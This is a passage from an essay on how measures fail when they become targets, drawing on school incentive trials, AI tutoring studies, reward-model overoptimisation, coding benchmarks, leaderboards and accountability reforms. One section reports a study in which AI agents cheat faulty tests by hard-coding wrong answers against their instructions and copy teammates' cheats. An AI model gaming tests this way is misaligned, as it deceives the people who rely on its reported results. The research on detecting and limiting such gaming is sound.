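|---|---|---|
| Kenya | +0.14 (government exam) | −0.02 (charity's exam) |
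| Andhra Pradesh | +0.27 (mathematics), +0.17 (Telugu) | +0.11 (science), +0.18 (social studies) |

Muralidharan and Sundararaman attributed the gains in science and social studies, the unrewarded subjects, to the gains in mathematics and Telugu. After controlling for pupils' improvement in mathematics and Telugu, they found that the bonus schools had almost no further advantage in the other two subjects. Presumably a child who reads better also learns more from a science lesson. The multitask model includes this case, in which work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier.

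They also suggest why the bonuses did so little damage. On a typical day a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching, so a bonus was less likely to crowd out good teaching. Teacher attendance did not improve, and classroom observers saw no difference between the groups. But when teachers were asked about the end-of-year tests, 64% in the bonus schools said they had done some special preparation, against 32% elsewhere, and 16% mentioned extra classes outside school hours, against 5%. Self-reports proved unreliable in Kenya, but in India pupils generally did better when their teachers reported such work.

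The design of the tests probably explains part of the contrast with Kenya. Nearly all the Kenyan government exams were multiple-choice. In Andhra Pradesh, a professional testing firm wrote the papers, most questions were not multiple-choice, and about 30% tested familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar form. Pupils gained on both these and the routine questions, and on both new questions and those repeated from earlier tests. The bonus also rose linearly with the average gain above a small minimum, so teachers had little reason to concentrate on pupils just below a pass mark.

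There are other possible explanations. The Kenyan prizes went to whole schools, and in India bonuses for individual teachers produced larger gains after two years than school-wide ones (0.28 against 0.15). Teachers' training may also differ between the two countries. Glewwe and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the Indian results, warn that some of the unrewarded questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have helped on those too.

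Still, the Indian trial counts against Strathern's unqualified version of the law, because test scores remained a reasonable guide to learning for two years after they became a target. Sometimes a target has no visible effect. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay for teachers made no difference to what pupils learned.

### Automating the practice problems

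A bonus makes people work harder for a proxy, whereas AI can produce the proxy for them, which is closer to what has happened with theorems. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam without computers. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

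The school had already placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions to give hints and never the full answer. Teachers supplied it with the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

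| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 64% | 32% |

Compared with classes without AI, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports the same main figures.

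The practice score failed as a proxy for learning in both versions of the program. Pupils with GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than pupils with a textbook, so a school that judged the program by practice scores would have badly overrated it. GPT Tutor did prevent the harm, and many accounts treat it as the success of this trial.

The exam losses seem to have come from copying. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores on the affected problems but did no detectable extra harm on the matching exam problems, where pupils who had studied a faulty solution would probably have repeated the fault. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, though pupils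 who were following the solution should have caught them more easily. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that wouldn't help pupils who learn nothing from copying a correct answer.

The exam served much the same purpose as an audit measure, since the AI could raise a pupil's exam score only by teaching the pupil something. It was not strictly an audit measure, because both the exam and the practice problems counted towards pupils' grades.

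### Trials since then

Later studies have had mixed results on whether AI help harms learning on average. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the group with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points. In 14 other experiments Contractor and Reyes reviewed, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, although many studies in this field test specially designed tutors instead of ordinary chatbots.

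The effect seems to depend on what the AI replaces. In the undergraduate trial, students who had AI write for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Students who mainly asked for explanations kept more of their gains. However, students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised, and only about seven had it write for them. Six experiments collected by Contractor and Reyes provide stronger evidence. Researchers randomly steered some learners towards using the same tool as a tutor, and test scores improved in four of the six.

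Study time also matters. Students in the undergraduate trial had a fixed period and mostly used all of it, so AI could change how they studied but not for how long. Homework has no such limit. Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. According to the summary in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after pupils adopted AI. Contractor and Reyes add that the loss was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users who spent as long on it as non-users did equally well in exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also concludes that AI reduced both study time and learning, based on millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform. Neither study randomised access to AI, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.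 Saved time also can't fully explain the losses, because the Turkish sessions had a fixed length.

In another experiment, a mathematics program set pupils the target of getting three answers right in a row. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, found that requiring this led more pupils to reach the target but did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. Combining the requirement with AI help after mistakes gave the most promising results, but these were only marginally significant.

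The study closest to mathematical research, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), looked at students learning to write proofs. Those who sent more messages to an AI chatbot got lower marks on the next exam, which they took without AI. But students who were less confident in their ability also used the chatbot more, so it's hard to tell whether using it lowered their marks or whether struggling students asked for more help.

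Evidence about workers is similarly mixed. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI than developers who had not used it. In another experiment, by Autor and colleagues, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps experienced lawyers can learn from a draft because they already know what to look for. If the same is true in mathematics, established mathematicians may learn a good deal from machine proofs that teach students very little.

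### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Pupils in the Turkish trial misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than other pupils, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, when they had not. Pupils could make these mistakes without intending to game the score, perhaps because they took success on the practice problems as a sign that they understood the mathematics.

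Accounting researchers call a related habit *surrogation*, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. A manager who wants satisfied customers, for example, may come to care only about the score on a satisfaction survey. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler studied this in *Lost in Translation* (2012), an experiment in which participants played managers carrying out a company's strategy. Participants whose pay depended on a single measure of the strategy were more prone to surrogation than those paid on several measures. In a second experiment, published in 2013, they found less surrogation among participants who had helped to choose the strategy.

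Surrogation differs from gaming because people believe they are serving the goal, which suggests a different remedy. Inspections and penalties may deter a teacher who knowingly coaches pupils in exam tricks, but they won't help one who sincerely thinks the exam is the purpose of education. Using several measures might help, partly because it reminds people that none of them is the goal. However, these experiments used short exercises about imaginary companies, and such reminders may be less effective for someone who has spent twenty years being promoted for publications.

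### Longer periods and larger institutions

Both teacher trials measured effects over two years and the Turkish trial covered four lessons, which may be too short to show how much gaming a target will eventually produce. In Kenya, the effect on scores under the prize formula grew from 0.13 in the first year to 0.22 in the second, and some teachers didn't fully understand the rules until the first prize ceremony. Muralidharan and Sundararaman expect teachers to become more sophisticated about the bonus formula if it becomes permanent policy. But Glewwe and colleagues think a permanent scheme might have led teachers to invest in lasting learning, though they add that Kenyan teachers often move between schools.

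Trials of this kind change the pay of existing teachers, but a permanent national scheme would also affect who becomes a teacher and who leaves. Muralidharan and Sundararaman think this could be a benefit, since the teachers who most favoured performance pay before the trial tended to be those whose pupils then improved most. Selection could also favour worse teachers, as it favours worse research methods in Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories.

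None of these trials paid researchers for results, and a trial that did would be hard to run. Mathematicians in different departments write papers together, so a bonus in one department would affect work in other departments. The outcome would be even harder to measure. A teacher can test what pupils have learned from a lesson the same afternoon, but the value of a theorem may take decades to become clear, and mathematicians have no agreed test of how well people in their field understand it.

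## Experiments with AI systems optimised for a score

Researchers can put much more pressure on a proxy in experiments on AI systems than in the school trials, and can measure exactly how much they apply. They often call their audit measure the *gold* measure.

Many of these experiments copy the way developers train chatbots. People choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, then optimise the chatbot for the reward model's score, which is a proxy for what people want.

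### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimise for a score is *best-of-n* selection. The system generates n answers to the same question, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With WebGPT, a system that answers questions by browsing the web, OpenAI found that choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a system to make high-scoring answers more likely.

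The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and ordinary ones shows how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-n selection it has an exact formula:

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is in nats. The formula follows from giving every possible answer a rank u, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. Ordinary answers are spread evenly across the ranks. The best of n answers has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the best and the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density among selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. It holds for any system and score, as long as there are no ties.

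Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a divergence of 0.6 nats, the best of 64 gives 3.2, and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per question, so experimenters generally use reinforcement learning to optimise further. In OpenAI's work on tasks such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

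### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Drawing an accurate curve with human raters would have been very expensive, so they replaced the raters with a fixed gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with its scores and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model for each proxy's score and recorded the gold score as well.

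The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

A higher α makes the early gain faster, and a higher β makes the decline start sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion answers. With a proxy of this quality, anyone using best-of-n selection would run out of computing power long before the results became worse than with no selection.

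Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance whatever their size. Over-optimisation was no worse when the optimised language model was larger, but the experiment compared only two sizes. A penalty on divergence had much the same effect as stopping early.

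The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest model of a noisy proxy, in which errors are independent and normally distributed, and optimising the proxy can waste effort but never reduce the goal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout a reward model's training data, the model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

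The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. The curves therefore show how well one neural network imitates another, but not where both differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their systems were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Later tests of the curves

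Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data, and Aouad and colleagues proposed one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection could reach. This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Under this rule, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

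They also proved that the same rule holds in a simplified model in which the values of answers are normally distributed. The rule implies that developers should increase the divergence they allow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons they collect. The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

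These experiments used a model as the gold standard, whereas *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. Sahoo and Shenk trained a language model on a deliberately poor proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%.

Most of this fall happened because the model stopped giving answers. It was supposed to put its answer on the last line, but its responses grew until a length limit cut them off. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. When the model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56% before training, but this is based on only about 35 cases. So the training may have done little damage to its legal reasoning, and a higher length limit might have prevented much of the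 loss.

### Passing tests and writing acceptable code

Software developers use automated tests as a convenient proxy for good code. The tests run a program and compare its output with the expected output. But the people who maintain a shared program also want code that others can read and build on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to add to the project. It estimated that the four passing submissions would need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken for a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests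 of their own, and three had poor documentation. The agent hadn't seen the maintainers' tests, and METR excluded several runs in which it had found the human-written solution online, so the tests seem to have left out much of what maintainers want.

In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and the changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR scaled the results to account for this inconsistency. After scaling, the models still scored 24 percentage points higher on the automated tests than in the maintainers' reviews. Maintainers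 would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, some for poor style and some because they didn't fix the problem.

Goodhart's law predicts that the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' scores will widen as developers optimise for the benchmark. A gap alone doesn't demonstrate the law, because if maintainers always accepted half of the code that passed, the test score would still be a reliable guide to progress. METR estimated that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but considers this weak evidence. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

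METR also gave each model only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because they are often written to check one particular fix and may reject others that work. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers accepted a rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

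There is also evidence that coding scores reflect useful ability. In METR's separate benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about half of the tasks that take a person an hour. That result roughly predicts its 38% pass rate on the 18 real tasks, which took people 1.3 hours on average.

Evidence from working developers supports the same conclusion. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers in early 2025. METR (2026) reported that newer models were speeding developers up, although its method of measuring this had become unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 7,524 changes that developers had added to OpenAI's coding tool Codex between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made these estimates, so the analysis relies on another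 proxy.

### Publishing only the best score

AI companies can also use a form of best-of-n selection on whole models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depends on these votes and the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing Llama 4.

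Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. Two identical copies of a model they submitted scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference between them. But a company that can choose which score to publish benefits from this kind of chance. If it tested 27 identical copies with 95% margins of that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

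Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of testing several versions, and gave it as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected even this to disappear as new votes came in.

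LMArena is right that new votes correct for luck. They played no part in choosing the model, so they work as an audit measure. But they don't correct for the fact that a company testing 27 versions also learns which one Arena voters like best, and that version may be no better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons on a test set of similar questions, up from 23.5% without that data, but improved little on other tasks. LMArena points out that this test set has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

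### How cheating spreads between agents

Developers increasingly run AI agents in teams that read and build on one another's work. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026) tested whether agents in such teams copy one another's cheating. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid registered each design and its predictions in advance.

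Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by breaking these rules, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned its wrong answer. Agents in teams could also read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, most of which were labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

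| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 7% |
| An empty team file and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The first large increase in cheating came from the statement about acceptance. When Vaid gave that statement to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams that had an empty file and no such statement.

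Rejecting cheats did little to stop them from spreading. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. One likely reason is that other agents can learn how to pass the faulty test even from a rejected cheat. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulated laboratories, bad methods spread because the laboratories that used them were more successful, whereas among these agents a method could spread even after a reviewer had caught it.

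Agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new work. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no accepted cheat. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

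Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it had already been accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and says researchers should test whether deleting rejected cheats from shared files stops the cheating from spreading.

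The models differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the percentages in the table describe that model, not AI agents in general. The agents also had an unusually strong reason to cheat, because honest work could never pass the tests. When honest work can pass, copying a teammate may spread good methods as easily as bad ones.

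### What mathematics benchmarks leave out

Most mathematics benchmarks give an AI system a problem or a statement and score the answer or proof it returns. Frieder, Bayer and colleagues argue in *Data for Mathematical Copilots* that this leaves out most of what mathematicians do. A finished proof doesn't record failed attempts, the reasons for choosing one strategy over another, or how its author thought of an intermediate result. Benchmarks also largely neglect other parts of research, such as forming conjectures.

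Mathematical benchmarks for AI systems can be subject to a form of Goodhart's law. Once developers compete on a benchmark, they may train on problems very similar to those in the test, or the test questions may leak into the training data. Scores then rise faster than mathematical ability.

Frieder and colleagues want new datasets based on what the mathematician George Pólya in 1949 called a "motivated proof". Such a proof explains why its author took each step, as well as why the step is valid. For Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, it might explain that the aim is to build a number that no prime on a given finite list can divide, and that multiplying the listed primes together and adding 1 is a simple way to do so. A benchmark could then score the reasoning as well as the result. But judging whether an explanation is illuminating is much harder than checking a proof,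 and a score for good explanations would be another proxy that developers could optimise for.

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores reflected mathematical ability is that, after the scores rose rapidly, AI systems began to solve long-standing open problems in 2026. Nobody had solutions to these problems, so none could have leaked into the training data, which makes the problems a good audit measure of the ability to find proofs. They don't measure what Frieder and colleagues say is missing, since a system can solve an open problem without explaining why the proof works or how anyone might have thought of it.

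## What happened when schools, hospitals and universities changed the rules

Governments often attach rewards or penalties to a figure they already collect, such as an exam pass rate or a hospital waiting time. Researchers can then compare results before and after the change. But governments don't assign the new rules at random, so something else may explain any difference.

*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) describes the main ways a study of one city's schools could mistake other changes for the effect of new rules. The mix of pupils may change. If middle-class families return, for example, scores will rise whatever the teachers do. A state or national change, such as smaller classes or a stronger economy, may happen in the same year as the new rules. An older local programme may also start to show results at that time.

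A comparison group helps with some of these problems. If scores rise by 8 points in a city that changes its rules and by 3 points in similar cities that don't, researchers attribute the other 5 points to the rules. This method, *difference in differences*, assumes that scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which researchers can partly check against earlier years. When places adopt a rule at different times, researchers get several such comparisons. The method misleads if places adopt the rule because of unusually bad recent results, which would probably have improved anyway. Even with a good comparison group, researchers need an audit measure to tell whether higher scores mean more learning.

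### Two tests in Texas

Texas introduced a state test in 1990. By 1994, pupils across the state had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) used a national test to check the scores on the state's own test. Teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, the state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's test was much the same. The national test had no consequences for Texan schools. Outsiders chose which schools took part, and each pupil answered only a sample of the questions, so teachers would have found it hard to coach pupils for it.

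Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group. On the national test they rose by about 0.13 to 0.15, much as they did in the rest of the country. The gap between white and black pupils shrank quickly on the state test but grew slightly on the national test. This contrast may be partly because the state test was too easy. Pupils who already had nearly full marks had little room to improve, which would make the gap look smaller and cause the state scores to understate the rise.

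Fourth-grade mathematics was an exception. Texan pupils improved substantially on the national test, and by more than pupils elsewhere, though they gained even more on the state test. However, the national mathematics results covered 1992 to 1996 and the state results 1994 to 1998, so half of the national period came before the full system of stakes was in place.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of about 0.5. School averages on the three other tests ranked the schools in much the same order (correlations of 0.71 to 0.88), but had little or no correlation with school averages on the state test (−0.07 to 0.21). Perhaps some schools drilled pupils harder for the state test than others did, so that it could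 still separate pupils within a school but not one school from another. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise because the schools came from one part of Texas and weren't a representative sample.

Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. As Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes, it seemed to contradict another study from the same research organisation, RAND, which had praised the state's progress on the national test. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one compared states after adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, while Klein and colleagues examined whether the state and national tests showed gains of similar size. Texas could have had both fairly good schools and badly inflated scores on its state test.

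### Probation in Chicago

Chicago raised the stakes of its own test in the 1996–97 school year. The district put a primary school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and the staff of a school that didn't improve could lose their jobs. In the first year, it put 71 schools with more than 45,000 pupils on probation. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to reach a minimum score or go to summer school, and those who failed again had to repeat the year. About a fifth of third-graders repeated the year.

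Jacob had individual pupils' records going back to 1990, so he could adjust for changes in who attended the schools and look for a break in the existing trend. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply after 1996, by more than expected from the earlier trend and by more than in other large Midwestern cities. The weakest schools gained the most. But scores on a separate, low-stakes test run by the state of Illinois did not jump comparably.

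The answers to individual questions help explain the difference. In mathematics, pupils improved most at calculation and number concepts, which the city's test emphasised, and little, if at all, at estimation, interpreting data and solving problems with several steps. In reading, they improved about equally in every skill, but most on questions near the end of the test, after allowing for difficulty. Jacob takes this as a sign that pupils were trying harder for longer during the test, which does not mean they could read better.

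Teachers also put more pupils into special education, which kept most of those pupils' scores out of the results. They held more pupils back in grades where the new promotion rule didn't apply. Scores in science and social studies, where results had no consequences, rose more slowly than scores in reading and mathematics, but they still rose, so the neglect was milder than the multitask model allows for.

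### Pupils near the pass mark

A school that needs a certain share of its pupils to pass gains nothing when a very weak pupil improves but still fails, or when a strong pupil does even better. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's 1996 reform and the 2002 introduction of No Child Left Behind, a federal law that required every state to judge schools by test results. After both reforms, scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. In an earlier version of the paper, they found mixed evidence of gains among the strongest.

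Teachers were sometimes explicitly told to divide pupils this way. Neal and Schanzenbach quote one teacher from a press report: "We were told to cross off the kids who would never pass." The teacher was also told to cross off those who would pass anyway and concentrate on the rest.

This problem comes from how officials turned scores into a target, so it would arise even with a perfect test. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh largely avoided it because they had no pass mark. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that where the pass mark is set determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different abilities.

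### Catching teachers who cheat

Some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' test answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt used two kinds of evidence to look for these teachers in the records of every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave from 1993 to 2000.

One was an unusually large gain followed by an unusually small one, because answers that a teacher fills in leave no knowledge behind for the next year's test. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against all others from 0 to 1, and calculated

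score = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class in the middle in both years scores 0.5. If a class is at the 95th percentile one year and its pupils fall to the 10th the next, it scores about 1.7 out of a maximum of 2. A class with an excellent teacher may also gain a lot in one year, but its pupils should keep more of what they learned.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for evidence of cheating in the answers themselves. The easiest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, so they searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also looked for answers that were too similar across the class, for similarity confined to certain questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. These patterns should be almost unrelated to swings in test scores in honest classes, but the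 two were closely related among the most suspicious classes. This let Jacob and Levitt estimate how many teachers were cheating without choosing an arbitrary cut-off.

Jacob and Levitt found cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classes a year. After 1996, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, where the new rules put the most pressure on teachers, but not in other classes. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a check in spring 2002, when the district retested more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. Scores fell steeply in the classes suspected of cheating, while the others kept their gains.

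Still, Jacob reports that the increase in cheating could explain only an extremely small part of the rise in the city's scores after 1996. Most of the score inflation came from legal activities, such as practising the kinds of question on the test.

### College and earnings in Texas

The evidence so far supports Campbell's law fairly well, but it mostly compares one test with another. Parents and governments want schools to improve children's later lives, and a school can't easily manipulate what its pupils earn at 25. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), Deming, Cohodes and colleagues followed about 890,000 Texan pupils who started high school between 1995 and 1999, under the system that produced the "Texas miracle".

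The state rated each high school by the share of tenth-graders who passed its exams, using the subject and group of pupils with the lowest pass rate. A school with too few passes was rated "Low-Performing", which could lead to layoffs or closure. The minimum pass rate rose by 5 percentage points a year, from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000. A school where about 40% of pupils would pass was therefore safe in 1995 but at risk of a "Low-Performing" rating by 1999, even if the school had not changed. Deming and colleagues compared year groups in the same school that faced different levels of this risk, and did the same for schools close to the higher rating of "Recognized".

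The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade. All effects except those on earnings are in percentage points.

| Outcome | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School close to "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| Completed a bachelor's degree | +1.3 | −0.7 |
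| Annual earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 | +2.4 |

The threat of the lowest rating helped weak pupils for years afterwards. The share of them at college rose by 1.9 percentage points, about a fifth more than usual for such pupils. In schools hoping for the higher rating, similar pupils ended up worse off, and their chance of a new special education placement more than doubled. Neither kind of pressure had a clear long-term effect on pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

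Deming and colleagues argue that each school did what was easiest for it. The schools in danger were large, with about 212 pupils in a year group, and only 56% had passed eighth-grade maths. They had too many weak pupils to keep out of the results, so they had to teach them. These pupils took more mathematics, including courses well beyond the level of the exam. The extra mathematics statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain in degrees and earnings. The schools near the higher rating had about 114 pupils in a year group, and 84% had passed. Moving a few pupils into special education could be enough to reach that rating, because their scores then didn't count. But those pupils no longer had to pass the exit exam to graduate, and they took less mathematics.

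One rule ignored any group that made up less than a tenth of the students in a year. Deming and colleagues found effects close to zero where the group was too small to count. If the results were due to something else about schools with struggling minorities, they should have appeared there too.

The study compares schools under more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether Texas would have done better with no ratings at all. Another limitation is that maths pass rates in some schools had begun to change before the pressure increased, though college attendance and earnings had not.

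These results don't contradict Klein and colleagues, who studied younger pupils and asked whether the size of the score gains was believable. Test scores can overstate progress even when the test leads schools to do something useful. The same exam led to both harmful and helpful responses in Texas, so a measure's quality alone doesn't determine what happens when it becomes a target.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

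Long waits had troubled Britain's National Health Service for decades. From 2001 the government gave each hospital and ambulance organisation in England a star rating, based mainly on a few key targets, most of them for waiting times. It published the ratings, and managers of organisations that did badly could lose their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without this system, so Bevan and Hood (2006) could use them as a comparison group in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

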